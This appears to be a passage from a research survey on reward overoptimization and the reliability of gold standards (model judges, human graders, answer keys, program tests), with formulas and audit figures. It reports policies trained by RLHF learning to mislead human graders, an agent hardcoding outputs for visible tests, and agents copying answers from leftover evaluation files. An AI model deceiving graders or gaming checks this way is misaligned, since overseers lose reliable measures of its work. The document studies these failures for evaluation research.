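A gold model has to judge the whole answer, so a fall in its AUC is harder to excuse. Suppose the gold model from the earlier example, which misses subtle gaps in proofs, detects every gross error. Its AUC is again 1 − q/2, where q is now the share of flawed proofs that contain only subtle gaps. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.9 during training, the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.55. The gold model has not changed, but most of the policy's flawed proofs now contain only errors that the gold model cannot detect.

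A fixed set of failures would not reveal this, because a gold model with frozen weights keeps scoring the same answers the same way while the policy shifts to mistakes outside the set. A fixed set is useful when the gold model itself may change, as commercial models do. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had a judge repeatedly score the same human-labeled answers, so that only a change in the judge could alter the results. When Li swapped one Gemini model for another, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs.

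A falling AUC also doesn't distinguish a competence ceiling from gold exploitation. In the rocket-engine task, Cieślak and Łubiński trained a design generator directly against the evaluator. The evaluator gave the generator's designs a 99.99 percent chance of being feasible, but only 1.8 percent were, and the overall AUC fell much as it had for the perfect evaluator. Sorting the late failures by kind helps separate the two explanations. If the evaluator cannot detect a kind of flaw, its AUC for that flaw should be near 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 means flawed answers tend to outscore sound ones, which suggests exploitation.

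Many gold models rank answers by quality instead of sorting them into right and wrong, but their accuracy is also a weighted average, here over easy and hard comparisons. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues that a policy's answers become closer in quality as it improves, and that evaluators are less reliable on close comparisons. Suppose a gold model ranks 95 percent of clearly different pairs correctly and 60 percent of close ones. If the share of close pairs rises from 20 to 90 percent, its accuracy falls from 88 to about 64 percent. The paper proposes updating the evaluator along with the policy. In a synthetic study, however, early and late gold scores would then not be comparable, because they would come from different models.

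### How many trusted labels a judge can replace

All these measurements need trusted labels, which are expensive. Prediction-powered inference can reduce the number needed by combining trusted labels on a small random sample with a judge's grades on a much larger one. If the judge passes 85 percent of the large sample, and its pass rate on the small sample is 6 points above the true success rate, the corrected estimate is 79 percent. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisier, so a precise estimate takes more labels.

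Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge's verdicts match the truth no more often than the policy succeeds, they can at most halve the number of true labels a researcher needs, however many verdicts the researcher adds.

The theorem assumes that true labels and verdicts are both yes or no, and that the verdicts are right at least half the time. It also assumes that the labeled answers are a random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the researcher knows nothing in advance about the judge's error rates or which prompts are hard for it.

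The proof first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to show that the judge can multiply the value of the labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. It then shows that ρ² cannot exceed 1/2. In the most favorable case, the judge rejects every wrong answer and errs only by rejecting some right ones. Because it makes at least as many errors as the policy, it rejects at least one right answer for every wrong one. A rejected answer is then no more likely to be wrong than right, which limits the correlation. If the judge and the policy both have accuracy b, then ρ² = (2b − 1)/(2b) in this case, which approaches 1/2 as b approaches 1.

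For example, suppose the policy answers 80 percent of questions correctly and the judge is also right 80 percent of the time. In the favorable case, out of every 100 answers, the judge rejects all 20 wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. Then ρ² is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375, and the multiplier is 1.6, so a researcher with 1,000 true labels and unlimited verdicts gets the same precision as from 1,600 true labels alone. If the judge instead misjudges 20 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, the multiplier is 1.36.

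The multiplier also depends on the number of verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives it as 1/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)), where n of the N judged answers have true labels. With 1,000 labels among 10,000 answers, the multiplier in the favorable case is 1.51 instead of 1.6.

#### When better answers get lower scores

A judge is even less useful when the policy correctly answers every question the judge would, and others too. Dorner and colleagues show that on yes-or-no questions the multiplier is then at most 1.125. Used without any true labels, the judge also ranks such policies in reverse order of accuracy.

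Suppose a judge grades a policy by comparing its answers with the judge's own, and the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. An early policy gets those 80 right and 5 more. It matches the judge on the 80 and on the other 15, where both give the same wrong answer, so it scores 95. A later policy gets 95 right and shares only 5 errors with the judge, so it scores 85. Accuracy has risen by 10 points while the score has fallen by 10, and someone looking at the score curve could easily mistake this for overoptimization.

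The doubling limit does not hold when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, because a judge's verdicts can then be more accurate than the policy's answers. If the judge makes half as many errors as the policy, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues ran experiments on a multiple-choice test and a chatbot benchmark, and found multipliers above two only when the best models of 2024 judged a much weaker one.

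### Judges with bounded error rates

Prior knowledge of the judge's error rates can break the limit. If a researcher knows what share of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, rearranging Zhou's formula for the pass rate gives the policy's true accuracy:

accuracy = (pass rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Here FPR and FNR are the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates. The denominator is the judge's discrimination, which fell from 0.31 to 0.06 in Zhou's self-training experiment. A one-point error in the pass rate shifts the estimated accuracy by about 3 points when discrimination is 0.31 and by about 17 points when it is 0.06. If a researcher has to estimate the error rates from the labeled sample, the formula is less precise in large samples than prediction-powered inference, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

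*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that requires only a range for each error rate. The method finds the failure rate and the two error rates that best fit all the labels and verdicts, while keeping the error rates within their ranges.

Their theory covers the extreme case in which the researcher fixes each error rate at a single value. If the values are correct, the multiplier is 1 + ρ²m/n, where n is the number of true labels and m is the number of answers that have only the judge's verdict. With the earlier figures of ρ² = 0.375, n = 1,000 and m = 9,000, the multiplier is about 4.4 instead of 1.5, and it keeps growing as the judge grades more answers. If the values are wrong, the estimate has a bias that more data can't remove. When failures are rare, most of that bias comes from using the wrong value for how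 often the judge rejects good answers.

In practice, Shen and colleagues calculate the ranges from the labeled sample itself, as intervals that should contain the true rate with 75 percent probability. This requires no outside knowledge, but the gains are much smaller. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this approach reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 percent, or about 30 percent when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence.

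Reusing error rates from an early stage of training would be a serious mistake. In Zhou's experiment, putting the judge's original error rates and its final pass rate into the formula gives an estimated accuracy of (0.94 − 0.651)/0.313, or 92 percent, but the true accuracy was about 20 percent.

Error rates also differ between policies that have never trained against the judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's discrimination was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. In one such comparison, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Researchers should therefore remeasure the error rates at each stage.

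### Checks a study could report

The most direct check is to measure how often the gold model agrees with trusted graders about which of two outputs from late in training is better. A study should report this accuracy separately for clear and close pairs, so that readers can tell a harder mix of comparisons from a real loss of accuracy. Some pairs should compare a late answer with an early one, because if every late answer has the same flaw, comparisons among late answers cannot show that the gold model overrates them all. The 42-of-80 audit of the story-writing policies had no early-versus-late pairs, and its margin of error was about 10 points. Reducing that to 3 points takes about 1,000 pairs. Even then, average accuracy could hide errors on the few answers with the highest gold scores, which best-of-n selects.

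A less demanding check is to compare the evaluator with one of different origin. *VeriFine* (2026), on training models to reason about physical tasks, compares the reward from its judge with the verdicts of a second judge that has reference answers. If the reward keeps rising but performance under the second judge does not, the system looks for uncertain and inconsistent cases to improve the first judge. Growing disagreement shows that something is wrong, but not which evaluator is at fault. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both evaluators may have reached their ceilings or may share an error, and even judges from different families often share errors. Both may also be right about an unrepresentative set of prompts. *Keep or Roll Back?* found that even a judge without errors would have kept some worse policies, because their gains did not carry over to new data.

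The third check is a random sample of trusted labels at each stage, which measures quality without relying on the gold model. Even a small sample can reveal a large discrepancy. Wang used 200 held-out problems with known answers. In one case, the judge's acceptance rate on them rose from 57 to 91 percent with no detectable gain in accuracy. But the samples were too small to rule out modest gains, and for two policies Wang examined more closely, the confidence intervals included improvements of up to 6 and 9 points. If accuracy is near 80 percent, measuring a change between two stages to within 3 points takes about 1,400 labels at each stage, or about 900 with a judge whose multiplier is 1.5.

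The labeled answers have to be a random sample, because labeling only suspicious ones would bias the estimate. But a random sample can easily miss rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 200 has an 82 percent chance of containing no dangerous answers. More labels from the same graders also won't reveal a flaw those graders overlook.

Checking at many stages also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 20 independent checks have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one. Li found that a standard test, repeated after every new observation, raised an alarm in 75 percent of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative accumulates evidence over time and keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit, however often the researcher checks. A study with only a few planned checkpoints could instead use a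 stricter threshold at each one, but this would make small declines harder to detect.

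## Human judgement as the gold standard

One remedy for a gold model's errors is to return to the human judges it replaced. No model then has to predict their judgements, but people can still misjudge an answer, and optimization can exploit their errors too.

### Curves that people scored

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used human scores two years before Gao and colleagues published their scaling laws. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using a reward model trained on labelers' choices between pairs of summaries. To see how far optimization could go, they trained a range of policies against an early version of this reward model, each with a different KL divergence penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

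Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers' preferences fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually people liked the summaries less as the reward rose. A policy about 250 nats from its starting point wrote long, poor summaries full of idiosyncrasies, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

Synthetic studies find the same rise and fall. At equal average reward, labelers also judged best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be about equally good, although reinforcement learning had moved further from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues later found much the same with a gold model.

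The human data cannot confirm the fitted formulas. They consist of win rates for a small set of policies, and a win rate cannot fall below zero, whereas the gold score in the formulas falls without limit after its peak. Finer human measurements could test the reinforcement learning formula's prediction that, whatever the values of α and β, the gold score returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

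*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared human and simulated curves directly. It trained proxies on labels from three sources, optimized 7B policies against them, and scored each policy using the same kind of source that had labeled its proxy's training data. In the table, variability is how often one verdict differs from the majority of three others.

| Source of labels and scores | Agreement with the human majority | Variability | Did the score eventually fall? |
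|---|---|---|---|
| 16 crowdworkers | 66% | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of simulated annotators, with random noise added to the training labels | 65% without the noise | 0.43 in training, 0.26 in scoring | Yes |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | up to 68% | 0.10 | No |

The judge that agreed best with people produced the least realistic curve. It also rated best-of-1,024 sampling far above reinforcement learning, which contradicted the human results. *AlpacaFarm* attributes the mismatch to people labeling inconsistently, which makes the proxy worse. A further test supports this explanation, because the decline also seemed to appear when the only change was noise in the training labels. Gao and colleagues labeled their comparisons without noise, so their curves may start to fall later than those of a similar proxy trained on people's choices.

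In both studies, people could still see that answers from late in optimization were bad. But they may find it harder to choose between a better policy's answers. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, two labelers agreed on 71 percent of pairs from a 6.7B policy trained only to imitate human summaries, and on 60 percent of pairs from a policy trained on feedback. That drop could be chance, since the second figure has a standard error of 6 points. The reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 70 to 62 percent, and that drop is less likely to be chance. One explanation is that the second policy's summaries were closer to each other in quality. If so, human scores would get noisier as a policy improved, even if its answers didn't mislead anyone.

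### Answers that fool their graders

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to fool people. They used two tasks in which they could check whether the policy's answer was correct. In one, a 7B policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7B policy wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem.

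The team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, for the reading task and 10 students with Python experience for the programming task. They had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct verdicts. No one judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

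The researchers checked hurried human judgements against work that other people had spent longer on. Three to five readers with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test in its suite. The suites averaged 34 tests and were also written without time pressure.

For the reading task, the team trained against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about the same kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In a pilot study for the programming task, graders wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. To imitate this, the team rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the suite. The correlation between this reward and a grader's verdict was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two graders.

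| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Graders' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. Assuming it stayed constant, the increase in wrong answers that people accepted is half the sum of the changes in approval rate and error rate. For programming, that is about 14 in every 100 programs, so nearly all of the additional programs people approved were wrong. With the task-specific reward model, graders accepted about 11 more wrong answers in every 100 and about 5 fewer right ones. Their final error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than random guessing, partly because the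 scoring counted "50 percent sure" as a rejection.

Graders spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of graders, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. The trained policy's fabricated evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a grader wrote. One such program passed only 27 percent of the full test suite. The untrained policy's attempt was more readable and passed 58 percent, but it often failed the first test a grader wrote.

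When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

Human graders serve as the gold model here. The policy never saw their verdicts, but it learned to exploit a proxy that shared their weaknesses. This happened even though the task-specific reward model had learned from better labels, made by people who judged without a time limit. The policies were small and weak by current standards, and people with enough time could judge their answers correctly. The experiment therefore shows that policies can exploit human judgement, not that their answers were too hard for people to judge. Wen and colleagues did not vary the graders' skill or time, so it is unclear how much more of either would have helped.

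### Cases that are hard for experts

Medicine provides newer evidence on experts and frontier models. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the system was correct 80 percent of the time and the physicians 47 percent.

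Researchers could measure this only because the diagnoses were already known. If they had instead graded each system by how often it agreed with a generalist, a perfect system would have scored 36 percent. MAI-DxO would have scored between 19 and 53 percent, depending on which cases it and the generalist got right and whether they made the same mistakes. A system that copied all of the generalist's diagnoses, including the wrong ones, would have scored 100 percent. On cases this hard, a single generalist's diagnosis is not a usable gold standard, and training toward it would make a strong system worse.

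The result is weaker evidence of how well physicians would grade someone else's diagnosis. They had to find the answer themselves, and checking a proposed one may be easier, as it probably was for the judge in the DeepMind mathematics experiment. But a confident, well-argued diagnosis might also persuade a physician to accept a wrong answer, just as arguments misled people in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Microsoft's figures do not include how often physicians accept a wrong diagnosis, which is the number that matters for grading.

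The figures also don't show that medicine has run out of human experts, because the comparison included only generalists, and hospitals would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. Working conditions also matter. In an earlier test on cases from the same journal, 21 generalists worked without textbooks, search engines or colleagues and got 19.9 percent right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The new study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not establish patient outcomes.

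### Testing aided judgement while experts remain

If people cannot judge well enough unaided, AI could help them. Researchers can test whether the help works by using sandwiching, a method that dates from work by Cotra (2021) and Bowman and colleagues (2022). They choose a task on which a model knows more than a group of non-experts but experts can still check the result. The non-experts supervise or question the model with some form of assistance, without consulting the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

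For example, suppose generalists alone correctly accept or reject 60 percent of proposed diagnoses, generalists with an AI assistant 75 percent, and specialists 90 percent. The assistant has closed half the gap between generalists and specialists. If a method repeatedly closes most of the gap on tasks where experts can check it, that is some reason to trust it where they can't, but not proof, because the model's lead over the people it helps will be larger there.

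In promising early work, Bowman and colleagues found that a person consulting a model did better than the person or the model alone, both on a multiple-choice exam and on the reading task that Wen and colleagues later used. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two newer human studies on topics where participants were unlikely to know anything the model did not. The forms of assistance it tested brought no overall advantage and did no better than letting people consult the model freely. It concludes that helping people outperform an already accurate model is not trivial.

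People who judge with an AI assistant's help are a poor gold standard if they have nothing to add, because the verdict is then mostly the assistant's, and the assistant may share errors with the policy. A study therefore needs to check how much people rely on the help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) used a suitable design for fact-checking. Some participants rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences without help, while others saw an AI fact-check with a warning that it could be misleading. All participants reported their confidence, so researchers can look for people whom the fact-check made confidently wrong.

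Sandwiching should also include a policy trained against the aided judges. Wen and colleagues' graders made far more mistakes after optimization than before, and an assistant that helps judges assess ordinary answers might likewise fail on optimized ones. Debate helped a model judge withstand optimization in the DeepMind experiment, but people may respond differently.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies sandwiching to people who want software but cannot fully specify what they want or check what they get. Experts, who know more about software than the users do, evaluate how closely the output matches the user's intent, though only the user can say what the software is for.

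### Taste and value

A summary, a story or a piece of personal advice may have no standard of quality beyond what people would conclude after careful thought, whereas a diagnosis can be wrong even if every physician agrees with it. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task this way, as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". Labelers were a cheaper substitute for the researchers and agreed with them 77 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with one another only 73 percent of the time, so even the people whose judgments defined quality did not all rank summaries the same way.

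In one example, labelers compared two summaries of a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. The first summary covers more of the post but wrongly says that she doubts whether to try on dresses. The second is accurate but leaves out most of her situation. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Even if they all understood both summaries perfectly, they could have disagreed about how much accuracy to give up for coverage.

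Optimization handles such disagreements badly. If the split reflects people in general, a reward model trained on it should score the first summary higher by log(4/3), or about 0.29. A policy that maximizes the score will write the first kind every time, although three readers in seven would prefer the other. This happens even though the reward model fits the vote correctly. Stiennon and colleagues warn that where people disagree about the right behavior, researchers' labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard, and that people from the affected groups should help define it.

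If considered judgement defines quality, a policy cannot produce answers better than that judgement can recognize. It can still outgrow the quick ratings that developers collect, like those that favored the flattering GPT-4o update. A policy might even predict what people would think after a week of reflection better than they could themselves. A hurried grader would then mark down some of its best answers, and the score curve would look like overoptimization.

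A closer look can also show that a supposed gold standard is flawed. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated the first three sentences of news articles above the human-written summaries in a standard dataset. The researchers suspected a mistake and reviewed a sample of 143 comparisons, including 20 in which labelers had strongly preferred the opening sentences. Of those 20 rejected summaries, 13 omitted a key point and 10 contained information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labelers had been reasonable and the problem was the dataset.

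This defense of human judgement has limits, because most questions of value also depend on facts. Whether a housing policy is fair depends partly on how it would affect rents, and a model might predict that far better than the people judging its answer. Some philosophers also hold that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks after reflection. If they are right, a model could outgrow its human judges in ethics as it can in medicine, but there would be no known diagnosis to reveal it.

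A policy could also change the judgement used to measure it. Stiennon and colleagues note that developers could use human feedback to make a model more persuasive and to manipulate people's beliefs. People who had talked to such a model for months might sincerely endorse its answers on reflection. Considered judgement can serve as a standard only if the policy did not shape it, so a careful study would include judges who have had little contact with the policy.

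Researchers can measure part of the problem by adapting Wen and colleagues' design. One group would judge answers quickly, and another would get more time, the relevant facts and the best arguments on both sides. If optimization raises approval in the first group but not in the second, the policy is exploiting haste or ignorance. If the second group stays divided no matter how long it deliberates, the remaining disagreement is probably about values, and a single gold score would hide it.

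## Answer keys and program tests as the gold standard

In the DeepMind experiment, authoritative commentary swayed the model judge's verdict, but it would not change the result of a script that checks whether the final answer is 204. An answer key or a suite of program tests applies the same standard to persuasive and clumsy answers, however capable the policy becomes. But it checks only what was written into it, so a key cannot separate sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and a test suite misses any fault that no test exercises. If the key or a test contains an error, the script grades answers against that error.

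### Errors in the key

Suppose 5 percent of the answers in a key are wrong. A model that answers every question correctly scores 95 percent, so any model that scores higher must be giving some of the key's wrong answers. In general, let e be the share of wrong keys, a the model's accuracy on the other questions, and m the share of wrong keys it matches. Then

score = (1 − e)a + em

If 5 percent of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95 percent. A model that misses 2 percent of the questions whose keys are correct but matches four-fifths of the wrong keys scores higher, at 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 97.1 percent.

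If m stays at zero and the errors fall evenly across easy and hard questions, they do little harm to an overoptimization study, because they multiply every score by 1 − e, which lowers the curve but leaves its peak in the same place. They do more harm when m grows. A model can match a wrong key because the key was in its training data, because it makes the same mistake as the key's author, or because developers reward it for matching.

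Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a case of the last kind, in which an optimizer automatically rewrote an AI agent's instructions for reviewing contracts. A bug had labeled some faulty contracts as compliant. When the agent correctly flagged one that lacked mandatory tax clauses, the wrong label made this count as a false alarm, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the instructions. The agent then agreed with the labels more often but reviewed contracts less well.

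### What audits of answer keys found

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) audited samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several frontier models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. Of 300 GSM8K problems, they removed 26 as badly written and corrected the answer to one, though elsewhere in the paper they give GSM8K's error rate as 5 percent. One of the removed problems begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. A model can still guess the intended answer to such a problem, so a flawed question lowers the highest honest score less predictably than a wrong answer key does.

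The audit found only a lower bound on the errors, because nobody inspected a question if every model gave the key's wrong answer. Those are the errors that inflate scores. For most of the benchmarks, flawed questions explained more than half of the models' apparent failures. The other failures were real, although many developers had assumed that only noise was left.

Error rates are much higher on questions that few people can check. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 2,500 expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of frontier models. They passed only 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. On the revised version, the average accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Experts made the final decisions, but models helped find the errors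 and propose repairs, so some of the gain could come from revised answers that match mistakes the models share.

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how far off an early estimate of the error rate can be. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that 7 percent of the problems in the original release were faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a later audit corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so 42 percent were changed or dropped. If correct answers to all 147 of those problems would have been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent on the old version.

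Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the new version while the ranking of models stayed similar. The errors had therefore affected the models' scores more than their ranking. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June 2026 with 87 percent on the main set and 88 percent on the hardest problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that one public problem contained a mistake and its answer key did not match the question as written, which several models had answered correctly.

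An answer key is therefore limited by the competence of the people who wrote and reviewed it. Strong models now help improve keys, but this also makes the keys less independent of the models they are meant to measure. Epoch AI's May 2026 announcement, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people then checked the flags.

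### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Program tests are also an imperfect gold standard. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model is given an issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove faulty ones. Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were still flawed.

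In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, which raised the question of whether the models or the tasks were at fault. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. For instance, one test file imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

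The 59.4 percent error rate applies only to the audited tasks, which were the ones that were hard for o3. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16 percent of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description and the rest were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent, just above the record at the time. Not all of them were strictly impossible, since a model might guess the required name.

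A model might also remember the name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning from a project's release notes. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. In the formula above, this memory raises m. OpenAI concluded from this evidence that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

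OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark, but retracted the recommendation within months. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. A pipeline of AI investigators with a human reviewer counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. An independent audit, reported in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

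A score of 80.3 percent when 30 percent of tasks are broken does not prove that models were matching errors, because some broken tasks are too easy. The engineers identified tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, though the AI pipeline found this in only 4.1 percent. If only the unsolvable tasks are counted as broken, the highest score a model could reach without matching errors is between 76 and 85 percent, a range that includes the record of 80.3 percent.

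### Code that passes and code that people would use

Unlike a proof checker, which examines every step of a proof, a test suite checks only a sample of a program's behavior and misses any fault outside that sample. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has twice measured how much this matters by asking reviewers whether code that passes the tests could go into a real project.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) made a small first comparison between hidden tests and human review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects and passed the original developers' hidden tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. Of those four, one had a fault in its core function, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.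 METR estimated that passing submissions needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified as reviewers, instead of METR's own staff. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks and 47 of the original human patches, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The AI-written patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The projects had accepted all 47 human patches years before, but the maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent approval received an adjusted score of 50 percent.

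Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Adjusted approval averaged 24 points below the benchmark score. Some rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so wrong solutions had passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to check. A researcher who uses tests as the gold standard needs to separate these two kinds of rejection, because only the first shows that the test results were wrong about whether the program works.

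The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, so the result does not prove that they could not meet the maintainers' standards. It is also unclear whether the gap widens as models improve. The benchmark score rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted approval, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

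### Visible and hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the gap without human reviewers. They wrote 30 tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. An agent receives a full specification and a set of visible tests, and can revise its program as often as its budget allows. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while hidden tests combine the same features, for example in a database query that joins two tables, groups the result and filters it. The hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification, and a reference program passes both sets.

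Agents from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, passed nearly all the visible tests. Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 points lower, depending on how the search was organized. The worst gaps grew with the size of the task, by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code, although size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation.

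Zhao and colleagues call this whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad. One agent asked to build a compiler produced 2,900 lines that stored the expected results for the visible test inputs, which is plainly an exploit. But an agent may also fail the combined tests because it tried to build a sound program and lacked the skill. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits a lack of skill at least as well as it fits reward hacking.

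Their measurements over successive search steps come closer to an overoptimization curve. More search did not close the gap between the visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the gap widened, especially in the worst runs. To show overoptimization, a study has to plot the hidden score itself, because the gap can widen even while both scores rise, if the visible score rises faster.

### Access to the check

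An agent can also pass a test by looking up the answer. In another of Wahi's cases, agents with file access worked in folders that still held results from earlier evaluation runs. The agents opened these files, found the expected answer to the current case and copied it. They scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract-analysis cases. With the files removed and no tools available, the same agent configuration scored 32 out of 47, or 68.1 percent. Across six sets of cases, agents that read the files always scored 100 percent, while scores without the files or tools ranged from 35.3 to 88.9 percent. These are single runs on small sets, but the 15-case difference on the contract-analysis set is much larger than the one-case variation Wahi saw between repeated runs.

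An error in the answer key exposed the agents that had copied it. In one case, the key required them to report an ordinary period in a contract's preamble as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do. The highest honest score was therefore 46, and a perfect score was evidence of cheating. Wahi now plants such impossible cases on purpose, but they catch only agents that copy every answer, since an agent that copied selectively could skip them.

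Access to the check is a separate failure from weakness of the check, and it needs a different remedy. Let s be the share of tasks that an agent solves honestly, c the share of the remaining tasks for which it obtains the answer, and w the share of its other wrong solutions that slip through the tests. Then

pass rate = s + (1 − s)[c + (1 − c)w]

With invented values of s = 0.6, c = 0.1 and w = 0.2, the pass rate is 71 percent. Perfect tests alone would lower it to 64 percent, perfect isolation alone would lower it to 68 percent, and both together would lower it to the true rate of 60 percent.

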